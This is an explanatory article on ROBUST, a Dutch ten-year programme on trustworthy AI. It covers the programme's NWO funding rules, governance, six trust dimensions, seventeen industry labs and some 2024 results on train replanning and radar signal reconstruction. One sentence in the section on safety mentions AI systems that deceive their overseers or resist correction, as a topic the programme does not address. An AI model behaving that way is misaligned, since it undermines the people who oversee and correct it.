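# ROBUST, the Dutch research programme on trustworthy AI-based systems for sustainable growth

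## How ROBUST was set up, funded and governed

ROBUST ("Trustworthy AI-based systems for sustainable growth") is a ten-year Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI). Maarten de Rijke, a professor of artificial intelligence and information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam, leads it. The University of Amsterdam (2023) put the total budget at €87.3 million when it announced the programme's main grant. Of that, €25 million comes from the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the national research funder. The budget is for 170 PhD students and 17 labs, which universities share with companies or public bodies. The labs work on AI for fields such as health care, energy, logistics and the media, and share broad aims for their systems, including accuracy, explainability and safety.

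### ICAI and its labs

ROBUST runs through the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a Dutch network of AI labs that started in April 2018. In each ICAI lab, as TU Delft describes the format, five PhD students work closely with companies or societal organisations for five years. The partners design the research agenda together, according to *LTP Robust*, ICAI's web page for the programme.

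ICAI says a lab should deliver a "twin-win" of open publications and solutions that the partners have tested in practice. According to the University of Amsterdam, De Rijke argued for this approach by saying that testing findings inside an industry brings research and practice together earlier, which improves validation. An AI model that does well on a university's data may fail at the hospital or railway that wants to use it.

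ICAI had about 30 labs before ROBUST. Seventeen more labs with five PhD students each makes 85 students per five-year round, or 170 over two rounds.

Small firms rarely have the staff or money for a five-year lab, so ROBUST planned "SME data labs" for them. In these labs, students spend up to twelve weeks on one specific problem, and the firm pays a relatively small fee. De Rijke and Kees van der Klauw, the manager of the Netherlands AI Coalition, discussed the plan in the coalition's interview *ROBUST* (2023). The coalition is an alliance of companies, public bodies and researchers that promotes AI in the Netherlands.

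### From call to award, 2020 to 2023

The €25 million comes from NWO's Long-Term Programme scheme, which gives ten-year funding to consortia of companies and knowledge institutions (universities, university hospitals, universities of applied sciences and public research institutes). The rules are in the call for proposals, NWO's *Lange Termijn Programma’s Strategiegedreven consortia met impact* (2020), which opened on 14 October 2020 and appeared in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, on 12 November.

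Applicants had to register an initiative by 26 January 2021 and submit an outline proposal by 22 April. Consortia competed only at the outline stage. NWO then reserved money for each outline it selected and gave the consortium twelve months to write a full proposal. Five referees from abroad reviewed the full proposal, and a committee scored it from 1.0 (best) to 9.0 on four equally weighted criteria: impact, long-term perspective, research quality and consortium composition. To be funded, a proposal needed an average of 3.4 or better and a score of 4.0 or better on every criterion.

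NWO selected ROBUST as one of two consortia in 2021. The Netherlands AI Coalition explained that ROBUST could now work out its plan in detail, and that referees and a committee would still assess the result. This is consistent with the call. Some partners, however, announced the decision as if the funding were already secured. In *Large AI project receives over €95 million for ten years* (2021), published by the Nijmegen university hospital Radboudumc, its AI professor Bram van Ginneken spoke of "guaranteed funding for the next ten years".

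The award became public in January 2023. Eindhoven University of Technology's *ROBUST AI program receives additional €25 million in funding* seems to date from 5 January, and Amsterdam's announcement followed on 10 January. Neither says when NWO's board made the decision. Some accounts place the award in 2022, probably because Eindhoven lists its ROBUST project as running from 1 September 2022.

### The funding rules, step by step

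Under the scheme, NWO matches the private cash a consortium raises euro for euro, until NWO's share reaches 30% of the programme's total budget. The grant must be between €9 million and €25 million. Private cash must make up at least 30% of the budget, and the knowledge institutions must contribute at least 10%, in cash or in kind (staff time and goods). In the standard case, NWO pays 30%, companies pay 30% in cash, knowledge institutions contribute 10%, and any partner except NWO can contribute the remaining 30%.

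NWO's standard contribution is 30% of a programme's budget, up to a ceiling of €25 million, which applies to budgets above €83.3 million. ROBUST has a budget of €87.3 million, so NWO's €25 million covers 28.6% of it.

The partners have published only two figures from the funding breakdown, NWO's grant and €7.5 million from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate. Holland High Tech, which works with NWO, gives only the same two figures in *NWO funds ten years of AI research with 25 million euros* (2023). The call's rules allow a partial reconstruction. The minimums below follow from the percentages in the call, and nobody has reported them as actual amounts.

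| Contributor | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NWO | €25.0 million | Reported |
| Companies, in cash | at least €26.2 million | Derived: 30% of €87.3 million |
| Knowledge institutions, in cash or in kind | at least €8.7 million | Derived: 10% of €87.3 million |
| Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate | €7.5 million | Reported |
| Remainder, from any partner except NWO | up to €19.9 million | Derived: what is left |

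Matching alone would have required €25 million from companies, but the separate 30% minimum raises that to €26.2 million. The ministry's money can't count towards that minimum, because the call excludes anything directly or indirectly from a public body.

The call's rules limit how much partners can pad the budget with in-kind contributions. Partners can value staff time at no more than €119 an hour. Discounts on commercial prices and the hours of academics with permanent posts don't count. The headline figure is therefore probably less inflated than in-kind totals can be, but part of it is still working time and equipment, and nobody has said how much.

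NWO also encouraged consortia to bring in companies early. At the outline stage, it reserved ten times the cash that companies had already pledged for the first five years, up to €25 million. The minimum pledge was €900,000 from at least two companies, which secured a reservation of €9 million. A pledge of €2.5 million secured the full €25 million. The University of Amsterdam already cited €25 million when it announced that the outline had been selected, so ROBUST's companies had probably pledged at least €2.5 million by then. The consortium still had to find the rest of the private cash during the following year. NWO would drop a proposal if fewer than half of the intended partners had joined after six months.

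NWO's €25 million grant to ROBUST was five-eighths of the €40 million available in the whole call. The economics minister, Karremans, told the Dutch parliament that the state was investing about €325 million in AI through ROBUST and several other programmes. NWO's grant and the ministry's contribution to ROBUST add up to €32.5 million, about a tenth of that.

### A smaller plan in 2023 than in 2021

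The programme shrank between selection and award, although the number of labs stayed at 17. The 2021 plan had a budget of over €95 million and 54 partners: 21 knowledge institutions, 23 companies and 10 civil society organisations. By January 2023 the budget was €87.3 million and there were 51 partners: 17 knowledge institutions, 19 companies that contribute funding, and 15 other partners.

The partners did not explain the change in their announcements. A possible clue is the remark in the Netherlands AI Coalition interview that securing the money took "a very long time and a lot of energy". The drop of four companies might also overstate the loss, because the 2023 count covers only *co-funding* industrial partners. A company that stayed on without paying could have been counted in the group of 15, which ICAI calls "collaborating partners" and Holland High Tech calls civil society organisations.

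The budget cut made the matching target a little easier to reach. A €95 million budget would have required 30 per cent, or €28.5 million, in private cash, about €2.3 million more than the smaller budget requires.

### Who runs it

NWO requires every Long-Term Programme to have a programme committee and an advisory body. The programme committee manages the programme and has to keep the separate parts of the research connected. The advisory body advises on strategy, and NWO prefers it to consist of experts who have no part in the programme. An NWO employee observes both. NWO also recommends user committees, in which companies and other users of the research follow a group of projects, but applicants decide whether to have them.

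The University of Amsterdam listed De Rijke's co-applicants as coming from Eindhoven, Delft, Nijmegen, Amsterdam and Maastricht, with one from a company, Eva van Rikxoort of the medical imaging firm Thirona. She presumably meets the call's requirement that at least one company representative help lead the programme. Thirona already had close ties to the hospital Radboudumc, as a spin-off of Radboudumc and the company Delft Imaging, and as the hospital's partner in an ICAI lab.

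ROBUST also has a committee for the social sciences and humanities. Darian Meacham took over from Nava Tintarev as its chair in March 2025, according to Maastricht University's *Darian Meacham appointed co-investigator in national ROBUST programme*.

The companies' money never passes through NWO. The University of Amsterdam, as the lead institution, reports to NWO every year on what the partners have contributed, and an accountant must certify these contributions after five years and again after ten. If a company fails to pay what it promised, NWO can take that into account when it settles the final grant.

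### Two phases of five years

A positive decision releases NWO's money for only the first five of the ten years, so the second five are less secure than the announcements suggest. Before the first five years end, the consortium has to submit a detailed work plan and budget for the second five, based on the results of a mid-term evaluation. NWO then decides on the rest of its contribution. The call at one point refers to the "eventuele" (possible) second period.

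The terms for company funding also changed after the first five years. The full proposal needed firm letters of support for every contribution in the first five years. For the second five, companies had to supply only letters of intent, for at least €900,000 in cash. When the partners announced the €87.3 million, most of the second half may therefore have been planned rather than committed.

The call sets no date for the mid-term evaluation. Eindhoven's project entry lists an end date of 31 August 2027, five years after the project's start, so the decision about the second phase is probably due before September 2027. As of December 2026, no outcome appears to be public. ICAI's *The 10th National SDG Report from NWO* (2026), a June news item on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, presents ROBUST as a model for linking research to those goals but does not mention the evaluation.

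The end date is unclear too. Maastricht University gives 2030, which doesn't fit a ten-year programme that began in 2022 or 2023. Counting from Eindhoven's start date, ROBUST would finish at the end of August 2032. (The UN goals have 2030 as their target year, and the two dates may have got mixed up.)

The recruitment plan follows the programme's phases, with 85 PhD students to be hired in the year after the award and another 85 five years later. It is harder to establish how many the labs have hired, because ICAI's programme page gives the target of 170 but no count of the students in post.

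A PhD position under the call lasts at least 48 months, so a student who started in late 2023 will finish in late 2027 at the earliest. According to Eindhoven's dates, the first phase will have ended by then, and the evaluators will have to judge mostly from papers and unfinished projects. In the Netherlands AI Coalition interview, De Rijke said that the students would write their theses in stages and could publish interim findings after a few months.

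### Does company money bend the research?

Companies in ROBUST help choose the research questions, pay part of the cost and in some cases hope to sell the results. The objection to such arrangements is that the money biases the research. A firm might block or delay a paper that makes its product look bad. Research can also drift towards companies' interests without anyone behaving badly, because researchers who need a partner's money will propose what the partner wants, and questions that no company would pay for never get asked. This objection doesn't depend on anything ROBUST's partners have done.

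On the 2023 budget, the rules put the participating companies' share of ROBUST's funding at 30% or more. Their share can't exceed about 53%, which is what remains after NWO's grant, the ministry's contribution and the knowledge institutions' minimum, and it would get that high only if the 15 other partners contributed nothing. Radboudumc's 2021 statement that the companies "largely" fund the programme therefore seems overstated.

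The call has some real protections against the cruder kind of interference. Company support has to be unconditional, so a firm can't hold back its contribution because a project has missed a milestone. All scientific publications from research NWO funds under the call must be free to read from the day they appear, and researchers must release the underlying data at the same time unless they can justify an exception. The partners had to submit an agreement on intellectual property, which NWO checked against its own rules. At least half of the private cash that NWO matches (€12.5 million of ROBUST's €25 million) must pay for research at knowledge institutions, under NWO's intellectual property policy.

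The protections have limits. The other half of the matched cash can go to research elsewhere, including at the companies. Data can be kept closed for commercial use as well as for privacy or ethics. An open-access rule covers only results that someone writes up. A company can't attach conditions to its money during the first phase, but after five years it can decline to pay for the second phase if it dislikes the results.

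The rules offer much less protection against the slower drift in what gets studied, because partners are meant to be involved from the moment researchers frame their questions. The 2021 plan gives some idea of the effect, with eight of its 17 labs for health care. Van Ginneken explained that in many fields it is hard to get this much money from industry, but firms that want to sell medical AI have to work with hospitals because they need the hospitals' patient data and doctors. That is roughly the pattern to expect if the objection is right. This dependence also gives the hospitals some bargaining power, since the companies can't easily get the data or doctors elsewhere.

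NWO's *KIC Langetermijnprogramma's 2024* (2024), a later call in the same scheme, no longer requires a share of private cash. A quarter of the partners' co-funding must still be cash, but the consortium can choose its own mix of public and private money. This change doesn't apply to ROBUST, which remains under the 2020 conditions for its full term.

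## What ROBUST means by trustworthy AI, and its seventeen labs

ROBUST starts from the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI respects laws and regulations, and ethical AI respects ethical principles and values. Robust AI has to be technically sound, and its makers have to take its social environment into account.

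ICAI's *LTP Robust Program Dimensions* (2024) repeats the EU group's division and says that ROBUST focuses on robust AI, in a technical and a "socio-technical" sense. The boundary is loose, because ICAI counts equal treatment and privacy as parts of robustness, and EU law requires both.

### Two routes to trust

ICAI describes two ways for an AI system to gain trust. The intrinsic way is explainability, which lets people see how the system works inside. The extrinsic way is to show, by proof or by testing, that the system meets guarantees that people can check. A doctor might trust a model that reads lung scans because it marks the spot that led to a high risk score, or, without seeing any reasoning, because it did well on scans from hospitals that had no part in building it.

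This vocabulary probably comes from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), though ICAI names no source. The paper distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic causes of trust and treats trust as confidence that a system will keep a particular "contract". It also argues that explanation is uniquely suited to creating intrinsic trust among general users. The Netherlands AI Coalition made almost the same claim in its 2021 summary of the ROBUST proposal.

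The paper's aim is *warranted* trust, meaning trust that the system deserves, and ICAI adopts that aim. Distrust is therefore sometimes the right result. The paper points out that an AI system trustworthy in every relevant respect may be prohibitively hard to build, so people can use an imperfect one well only if they know when to doubt it.

### The six dimensions

ICAI's six dimensions of trustworthy AI are accuracy, explainability, reliability, repeatability, resilience and safety. Explainability is the intrinsic route to trustworthy AI, and ROBUST wants guarantees for the other five. That is probably why the 2021 announcements mentioned only five dimensions.

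Accuracy is how often a system gets the right answer, and ICAI adds that it includes "well-defined and explained contexts of usage". The MERAI lab in Nijmegen, for example, studies AI for lung cancer screening. One of its 2024 papers is about using a risk model to identify people who need a scan only every two years. A model accurate enough to flag suspicious scans for a radiologist might not be accurate enough for this, because a cancer it missed would have longer to grow.

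In Maastricht University's *ROBUST and reliable*, Nava Tintarev, a professor of explainable AI, illustrates explainability with a hiring model that learns from everything known about jobseekers and arrives at an ideal shoe size. A recruiter who can see what the model relies on can reject the result.

Reliability normally means that something works consistently. ICAI also counts "parity with respect to sensitive attributes" as part of reliability, so a reliable system should, for instance, treat women and men equally. Tintarev mentions Amazon's hiring algorithm, which learned from mostly male successful candidates and failed to recognise women as viable ones. ICAI doesn't say which kind of parity it means. A hiring model can select men and women at the same rate or have the same error rates for both, but it generally can't do both if the share of qualified applicants differs between the groups.

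A repeatable system gives the same result when someone runs the same analysis again. ICAI also asks for audit trails, which record how a result came about. The AI for Parkinson lab measures tremor and arm swing with wrist sensors. If a patient's score gets worse between two visits, the neurologist needs to know that the disease, rather than a change in the software, caused the difference.

Resilience covers two problems. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a model fail. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The ASMPT lab, which works on chip manufacturing, has to deal with distribution shift because the devices vary so much and examples of defects are rare. According to ICAI, one of the lab's projects develops models that detect machine data unlike anything they were trained on.

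ICAI counts "privacy-preserving machine learning" as part of safety. The GENIUS lab has published on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The MERAI lab has compared how well a "privacy-preserving" version of the language model Llama and human experts label radiology reports.

The Dutch word *betrouwbaar* means both "reliable" and "trustworthy", so "reliable AI" in the partners' English texts can refer to one dimension or to the whole programme. *Veiligheid* means both "safety" and "security", which is probably why the Netherlands AI Coalition lists security where ICAI lists safety.

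A bigger problem is that the glosses set no thresholds, such as how accurate a system has to be or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Almost any machine learning project could claim to work on at least one of the six dimensions.

### Whatever happened to the charters?

Under the 2021 proposal, ROBUST would make the dimensions more precise by formalising the reliability of an AI system in "charters", which the Netherlands AI Coalition described as explicit guarantees about the system's intended behaviour. Maastricht University called them "contracts", as does the October 2025 entry on ROBUST in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a database of national AI policies. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* also uses the term "contracts", so the charters were probably the paper's contracts under another name.

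None of these descriptions gives an example, but a charter for an AI system that suggests switching actions on an electricity grid might promise that no suggestion will overload a cable as long as demand stays within a stated range. It would also describe the tests that support this promise. The grid operator could then check the claim and would know to stop relying on the system when demand left the range.

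No lab appears to have published a charter. In its 2024 text on the dimensions, ICAI still asks for "verifiable guarantees" but doesn't mention charters, and no title in its *ROBUST Publications 2024* (2024) contains "charter" or "contract". Labs may have agreed guarantees privately with their partners, or written them under a different name. But if ROBUST has dropped the idea, it has lost the part of its plan that would have let outsiders test whether its systems are trustworthy.

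Companies may not want charters either. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2026), argue that commercial providers have a strong incentive not to advertise their products' limits. In several ROBUST labs, the partner company that might sell the product also has the data needed to write a good charter.

### What "safety" leaves out

ROBUST's idea of safety concerns AI systems that do a specific job. *Responsible AI is created together*, an article from LAB42, the University of Amsterdam's AI building, gives the examples of a medical system that prescribes the wrong treatment and a self-driving car that causes an accident. ICAI's programme texts do not discuss the control of highly capable AI, such as systems that deceive the people overseeing them or resist correction. This is not very surprising for a 2021 proposal about scans, trains and power grids. The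 closest title in the 2024 publication list is that of a GENIUS paper on the practical difficulties of using human feedback to align large language models with human values.

Some people in the programme think researchers are too vague about safety. De Rijke, Clara Sánchez, another ROBUST applicant, and Roel Dobbe of TU Delft are co-authors of the review by Mehrotra and colleagues. An NWO Long-Term Programme grant, apparently ROBUST's, paid for part of the work. The reviewers screened 235 papers from two AI ethics conferences and compared the 43 that met their criteria with an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43, resilience in four, and safety and reliability in three each. In 34 papers, the reviewers found no explicit method for verifying or validating trustworthiness.

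The reviewers also argue more broadly that research on trustworthy AI favours technical precision over social and institutional questions, including who gets to decide what counts as trustworthy. ROBUST's six dimensions are open to the same criticism, since most of them are properties of a system that an engineer could measure. The review's selection of papers probably exaggerates the imbalance, though, because it excluded papers that discuss trustworthiness without measuring it or putting it into practice, and these are the most likely to deal with power and institutions. The selection is less likely to explain the lack of validation, because the reviewers chose papers with a concrete approach to measurement.

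### The labs and their partners

ICAI numbers its labs, and numbers 30 to 46 are the seventeen that ROBUST added. The 2024 publication list confirms twelve of them. For the other five:

- The Jheronimus Academy of Data Science in Den Bosch, or JADS, lists REM and ILUSTRE as ROBUST labs.
- Erasmus MC's *ICAI Stroke Lab* places STROKE in the programme.
- TU Delft's *ICAI Lab 'AI for Energy Grids' kicks off new series* does the same for the energy lab.
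- Open Access Government's *Trustworthy AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2024) confirms ASMPT.

Two labs seem to have changed their names. Eindhoven University of Technology announced in 2023 that ROBUST would extend its mobility lab with the chipmaker NXP. AI-FAIR, whose papers are about car radar, is probably that extension. TU Delft announced a lab called TROIKA, on building shared knowledge structures. ICAI has no lab of that name, but GENIUS has two of the partners Delft named for such a lab in 2021.

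The partners' names below come mainly from two ICAI lists, one of labs in Nijmegen and one of labs in Delft, Leiden and Rotterdam, and from the universities' announcements. An asterisk marks a research problem inferred from the titles of a lab's 2024 papers.

| Lab | Knowledge institutions | Partners | Problem studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIMRI | Erasmus MC, Erasmus University Rotterdam | GE HealthCare | MRI diagnosis of neurological, muscle and bone diseases |
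| AI4MRI | Leiden University Medical Center, Leiden University | Philips | Faster MRI, and good scans of patients who move |
| Healthy AI | UMC Groningen, Radboudumc, University of Twente | Siemens Healthineers | Prostate MRI* |
| MERAI | Radboudumc | MeVis Medical Solutions | Lung cancer screening* |
| CARA | Radboudumc, Amsterdam UMC | Abbott | Images from inside the coronary arteries* |
| STROKE | Erasmus MC, Erasmus University Rotterdam | Philips | Stroke care from the emergency call to rehabilitation |
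| AI for Parkinson | Radboudumc, Radboud University | Verily | Measuring symptoms in daily life* |
| FEP | Eindhoven University of Technology | GN Hearing | Efficient methods for reasoning with probabilities* |
| REM | University of Amsterdam, JADS | DPG Media | Recommending, explaining and generating news |
| TAIM | Maastricht University, University of Amsterdam | RTL | Bias and diversity in personalised media |
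| AI for Energy Grids | TU Delft, University of Twente, Radboud University, HAN University of Applied Sciences | Alliander | Getting more capacity from the electricity grid |
| ILUSTRE | JADS, University of Curaçao | LaNubia, Aqualectra, WEB Bonaire, Alliander, KPN, CIWC, Curaçao's economics ministry | Water and electricity supply in the Dutch Caribbean |
| RAIL | TU Delft, Utrecht University | ProRail, NS | Planning train movements and recovering from delays |
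| AI-FAIR | Eindhoven University of Technology (probably) | NXP (probably) | Interference between car radars* |
| ASMPT | Radboud University | ASMPT | Chip inspection and process control |
| GENIUS | TU Delft, Maastricht University | DSM-Firmenich, Kickstart AI | Shared knowledge structures and decisions made with AI |
| SAFEGUARD | JADS | Deloitte | How deep neural networks behave; automated model building* |

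Seven of the labs work on health care, or eight counting FEP, whose partner makes hearing aids. Medical imaging is the largest group, with five labs that work mainly on images. STROKE also has a project on image-guided treatment. Philips, GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers, which all make MRI scanners, each have at least one lab. Of the other nine labs, two work in media, two in energy and water, two in transport and three in industry and business.

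Labs in the same field have some contact with each other. TAIM and REM held a joint event with two other media labs in April 2025, according to Maastricht University's *Trustworthy AI in Media Lab*.

### Do the labs serve the UN goals?

The University of Amsterdam's *UvA-led consortium wins NWO support for long-term programme on trustworthy AI* (2021) said that the labs would stand out for the economic opportunities they created and their contributions to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Esther Smit, ICAI's business manager, told LAB42 that every ICAI lab has committed to at least one of these goals.

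Smit's examples are the overloaded Dutch power grid and the supply of energy and clean water in the Caribbean, and the labs behind them fit the goals best. Alliander's grid company serves about a third of the Netherlands. According to ICAI's *AI for Energy Grids Lab*, the energy lab aims to speed up the calculations used in grid planning and let local stations control energy flows themselves. ICAI's *ILUSTRE Lab* describes projects on desalination, predicting electricity demand and maintaining pipes and cables. Curaçao wants half of its energy to be renewable by 2030. ILUSTRE plans for its PhD students to test their algorithms at the utility companies for an extended period at least once a year.

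For most other labs, the link to the goals is easy to make and not very informative. One of the UN's goals is good health, so any medical lab qualifies. JADS's *Responsible Media Lab* connects REM to peace, justice and accountable institutions. TAIM's projects, listed in ICAI's *TAIM Lab*, include fair access to a diversity of voices, but also the best position for adverts in video-on-demand. A commitment this broad can't have excluded many proposals.

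De Rijke has described the goals as aimed at reducing poverty, inequality, injustice and climate change. The seventeen labs fit that list rather poorly. None has poverty as its main subject, two are mainly about the energy transition, and TAIM is the clearest case of a lab concerned with inequality. The UN has split its goals into 169 targets, many of them numerical, but ICAI's general texts on ROBUST don't specify which targets the programme serves or how to measure a lab's contribution. A hospital lab may well do more good than a lab with a more obvious link to the goals, but nobody could tell that from the commitments alone.

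### Social scientists and philosophers in the programme

Tintarev, the first chair of the social sciences and humanities committee, said these disciplines were there "to keep us on our toes a bit" and to keep the researchers thinking about the wider effects on society. She gave the example of a news recommender system, whose designers have to decide whether to give all voices equal attention or make the majority opinion the most prominent. They can't settle this by testing accuracy, because the answer depends on which theory of democracy they start from.

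The committee's role seems to be purely advisory, since neither ICAI nor Maastricht University mentions any power to change or stop a lab's project. ICAI's *SSH Advisory Committee Check-in* announces a one-hour, invitation-only online meeting on Tuesday 9 April (the weekday implies 2024). Dobbe was to give a ten-minute talk called "Defining trustworthiness within ROBUST", followed by half an hour of discussion. So the programme was still working on its central concept more than a year after the award. The discussion may have had some influence, since Dobbe and De Rijke later wrote the 2026 review together.

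Social researchers inside the labs may have more effect, because they work alongside the people building the systems. Leiden University's *ROBUST AI programme receives 25 million euros from Dutch Research Council* (2023) reports that Bram Klievink's governance group in AI4MRI studies how the new technology affects the workplace. According to ICAI, one of the STROKE lab's projects studies when physicians trust a prediction and accept partly automated control. ILUSTRE has a project on public support for AI in critical infrastructure. TU Delft's *Launch AI for Energy Grids Lab and Think Tank series* (2023) explains that Dobbe is also one of three policy researchers in the energy lab who work on the responsible design and governance of AI for the grid.

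## Results from tests on recorded and simulated data

ICAI's loosely kept list of ROBUST publications for 2024 has 56 entries from twelve labs. Four titles appear twice, two from GENIUS and two from the car radar lab AI-FAIR, which leaves 52 papers. One of the repeated radar papers is dated 2024 in one entry and listed under a 2023 conference in the other. GENIUS and AI-FAIR account for 25 of the 52 papers, while RAIL, Healthy AI and AI4MRI have one each. Some of this difference may come from how the labs report their work.

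Some of the work is also older than the labs. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues collected the papers for *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of research on robustness, in July 2022 and posted it that October, before the labs existed. Three months later, the University of Amsterdam's *ROBUST AI programme receives additional €25 million in funding* (2023) described the labs as still to be set up. ICAI dates the survey to 2024, which is probably the date of a later journal version. Several of the survey's Delft authors have other papers on the GENIUS list, so its inclusion there isn't an accident, but ROBUST is unlikely to have paid for it.

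### Who paid for a paper?

The funding statement, usually at the end of a paper, is better evidence. ROBUST's project number at NWO is KICH3.LTP.20.006, and researchers cite it to show that the grant paid for at least part of their work. But a search for the number will miss some papers. In *Replanning in Advance for Instant Delay Recovery in Multi-Agent Applications* (2024), Hanou, Thomas and colleagues credited the "NWO LTP-ROBUST RAIL Lab" by name and gave no number. They also thanked a programme of the US National Science Foundation, presumably because two of the four authors work at the University of New Hampshire. Even when a paper clearly credits ROBUST, other funders can have paid for part of the work.

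On its "Scientific Impacts" page, ICAI features a study in which AI outperformed radiologists at detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans. ICAI says that Henkjan Huisman, the director of ROBUST's Healthy AI lab, coordinated the research, but doesn't name a funder. A lab director can hold several grants at once, so Huisman's role doesn't establish who paid for the study. ICAI's 2024 list doesn't include it either. The lab's only entry there is a paper on whether to use AI with MRI during active surveillance, when doctors monitor a prostate cancer instead of treating it straight away. On this evidence, the study shouldn't count as a result of ROBUST.

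### Replanning a delayed train

Both of RAIL's papers on delayed trains credit the lab. The first is about railway hubs, which consist of a station and the nearby tracks where trains are parked and serviced. If a train leaves late, its planned route may now cross another train's path. Operators still work out the new route by hand.

Hanou and colleagues had a computer work out the answers before anything went wrong:

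1. Pick one train and treat all the others as moving obstacles that keep to their plans.
2. For every point on the track, work out when the other trains block it. A 600-metre train at 10 metres per second takes 60 seconds to pass a point. If its front arrives at second 100 and the safety margin behind it is 100 seconds, no train can follow through that point before second 260. The times left over are the safe gaps.
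3. For each stretch of track and each gap, write the arrival time as a function of the time *t* at which the train is ready. If the stretch takes Δ seconds and a train can start across it from α until β, the arrival time is α + Δ for a train that is ready early and has somewhere safe to wait, and *t* + Δ for one that is ready between α and β. From β onwards the gap is useless.
4. Chain these functions along whole routes and search for the earliest arrival. Repeat the search for later and later starts, until there is a best plan for every possible delay.
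5. When the train is late, look up the plan.

Suppose a train takes 100 seconds to cross a stretch of track, and the gap there runs from second 260 to second 500. A train ready at second 200 waits until second 260 and arrives at 360, while one ready at 300 leaves immediately and arrives at 400. A train ready at 500 needs a later gap or another route. Computing all these plans in advance is feasible because their number grows only in proportion to the number of gaps.

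Hanou and colleagues tested the method on the layouts of two Dutch hubs, Enkhuizen, with eight tracks, and Heerlen, with 29. One scenario followed the real timetable for a Tuesday morning in October 2023, with 13 trains. They constructed or randomly generated the other scenarios, which had up to 50 trains. Once a delay was known, looking up a stored plan took nanoseconds, while starting a new search took at most a few milliseconds. They also state a theorem that the late train has its new plan before news of the delay, travelling at the speed of light, could reach any other train.

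This difference of three milliseconds hardly matters for a railway, where trains often run two minutes apart. The more useful result is that, with 50 trains, the computer needed less than a third of a second to prepare for the next delay. In about 80% of cases, the best plan was to take the same route later. The experiment measured computing time but not how many minutes of delay the plans would save compared with human operators' decisions.

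The method's main weakness is that no other train may change its plan, and on a busy line there may be no large enough gap. *Introducing flexibility in any-start-time safe interval path planning* (Kemmeren, 2025), a Delft master's thesis, proposed an extension called FlexSIPP, which *Precomputing Multi-Agent Path Replanning Using Temporal Flexibility* (Hanou, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2026) generalised. FlexSIPP first calculates every other train's "flexibility", which is how long that train can wait at a given point without changing the order of the trains or delaying a third one. The calculation runs backwards from the train's destination, adding up the spare time along the way and cutting it off wherever another train is due. The late train may go first until the other train's flexibility runs out, at the "tipping point", after which it has to wait.

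The test case for FlexSIPP was the Eurostar, which uses the high-speed line between Rotterdam and Schiphol airport. On that line, 69% of trains are punctual, against 89% on the rest of the Dutch network. When the line closes, its trains have to go through The Hague and Leiden and fit between the regular services. The tests covered four scenarios based on real events. In one, with 93 trains over almost four hours, FlexSIPP made room for the Eurostar by holding one regular train in Delft for 72 seconds and another in The Hague for 68 seconds.

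It is less clear how much of this was new. Hanou and colleagues write that the timetable is too tight for the 2024 method to fit in a complete route, but in their results that method found routes in all four scenarios. In three of them, FlexSIPP found three more routes than the 2024 method, so what it added here was a wider choice of routes.

The team also had no human benchmark for its tipping points in the Eurostar test. Dutch traffic controllers work from handling documents that set tipping points in advance, such as seven minutes for regular trains between The Hague and Leiden, but no such document exists for the Eurostar detour. According to Kemmeren, controllers rely on their own expertise when several trains are late and the documents don't apply. They would most need a tool like FlexSIPP then, but it replans only one train at a time. It can process a series of delays one after another,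 but the team tried this only in a simulated maze, with 25 delays in a row.

Further tests in simulated mazes and warehouses give a better idea of when the extension helps. In the mazes, FlexSIPP's plans had 6% to 14% less total delay than the older method's when the original plans had little or no slack added, and 34% to 40% less when they had the most slack. In the warehouse, where the paths crossed more often, there was practically no gain. Across all the settings, FlexSIPP found no plan in 27% to 47% of runs, and someone would then have to replan everything.

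Neither paper uses machine learning, although the programme is about trustworthy AI. One advantage is that anyone can check the reasoning behind the plan, which never puts two trains in the same place at once if the tracks, speeds and movements of the other trains match the model. This guarantee, with its conditions stated, is close to the "charters" of the 2021 proposal. The code for both papers is public, and the 2024 layouts came from public websites, but outsiders can't rerun the Eurostar test because it used confidential infrastructure data from ProRail.

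### Bad radar signals and bad scans

Tocchetti and colleagues argue that natural disturbances, such as noise in a photo taken in poor light, are a common real-world problem and need more attention. Several ROBUST labs work on them.

AI-FAIR's problem is that car radars disturb each other. When another car's radar transmits at the wrong moment, it ruins part of the signal that comes back from the road. One standard remedy is to discard the ruined samples and reconstruct the scene from the rest, on the assumption that only a few objects reflect strongly. An algorithm starts with a guess *x* about where those objects are and improves it over and over:

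new *x* = shrink(*x* + μ · Aᵀ(*y* − A*x*), λ)

Here *y* is the part of the signal that survived, and A describes what signal a given scene would produce. The term *y* − A*x* is therefore the mismatch between the guess and the measurement. The algorithm corrects the guess by a step of size μ, and "shrink" then sets every reflection weaker than λ to zero and reduces the others. This can take hundreds of rounds, and an engineer has to choose μ and λ by hand.

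Deep unfolding turns these rounds into a neural network. The designer fixes a small number of rounds, perhaps ten, and makes each one a layer with its own μ and λ. Training on example signals then finds the settings that give the best reconstruction after the last layer. The network is much faster, which matters in a moving car. It is also easier to inspect than an ordinary network, since each layer still performs a known step and has only a few learned numbers. The settings depend on the training examples, so a type of interference missing from them could still lead to poor reconstruction.

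Three of the nine AI-FAIR papers on the 2024 list use deep unfolding, and two others use generative models to clean up the signal. Another covers how to evaluate methods for removing interference, which is a good sign because every lab can report success if each chooses its own test.

The imaging labs have a similar problem with poor input. In AI4MRI's paper, a model estimates how badly a patient's movement has spoiled an MRI scan, so that the software can choose a suitable way to reconstruct the image. In one of CARA's three papers, a model finds areas where the signal has faded in images from inside the coronary arteries and grades how serious the loss is. (The other two are about labelling the tissues in such images automatically.) Both models assess image quality, which is useful for warranted trust because a doctor can then know which scans the AI is likely to get wrong.

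TAIMRI and FEP are further from a finished application. Two of TAIMRI's three papers are about producing MRI maps of measured tissue properties, and the third is about classifying nerve tumours before surgery. Most of FEP's six papers are about methods for calculating with probabilities, and two of the six present software packages.

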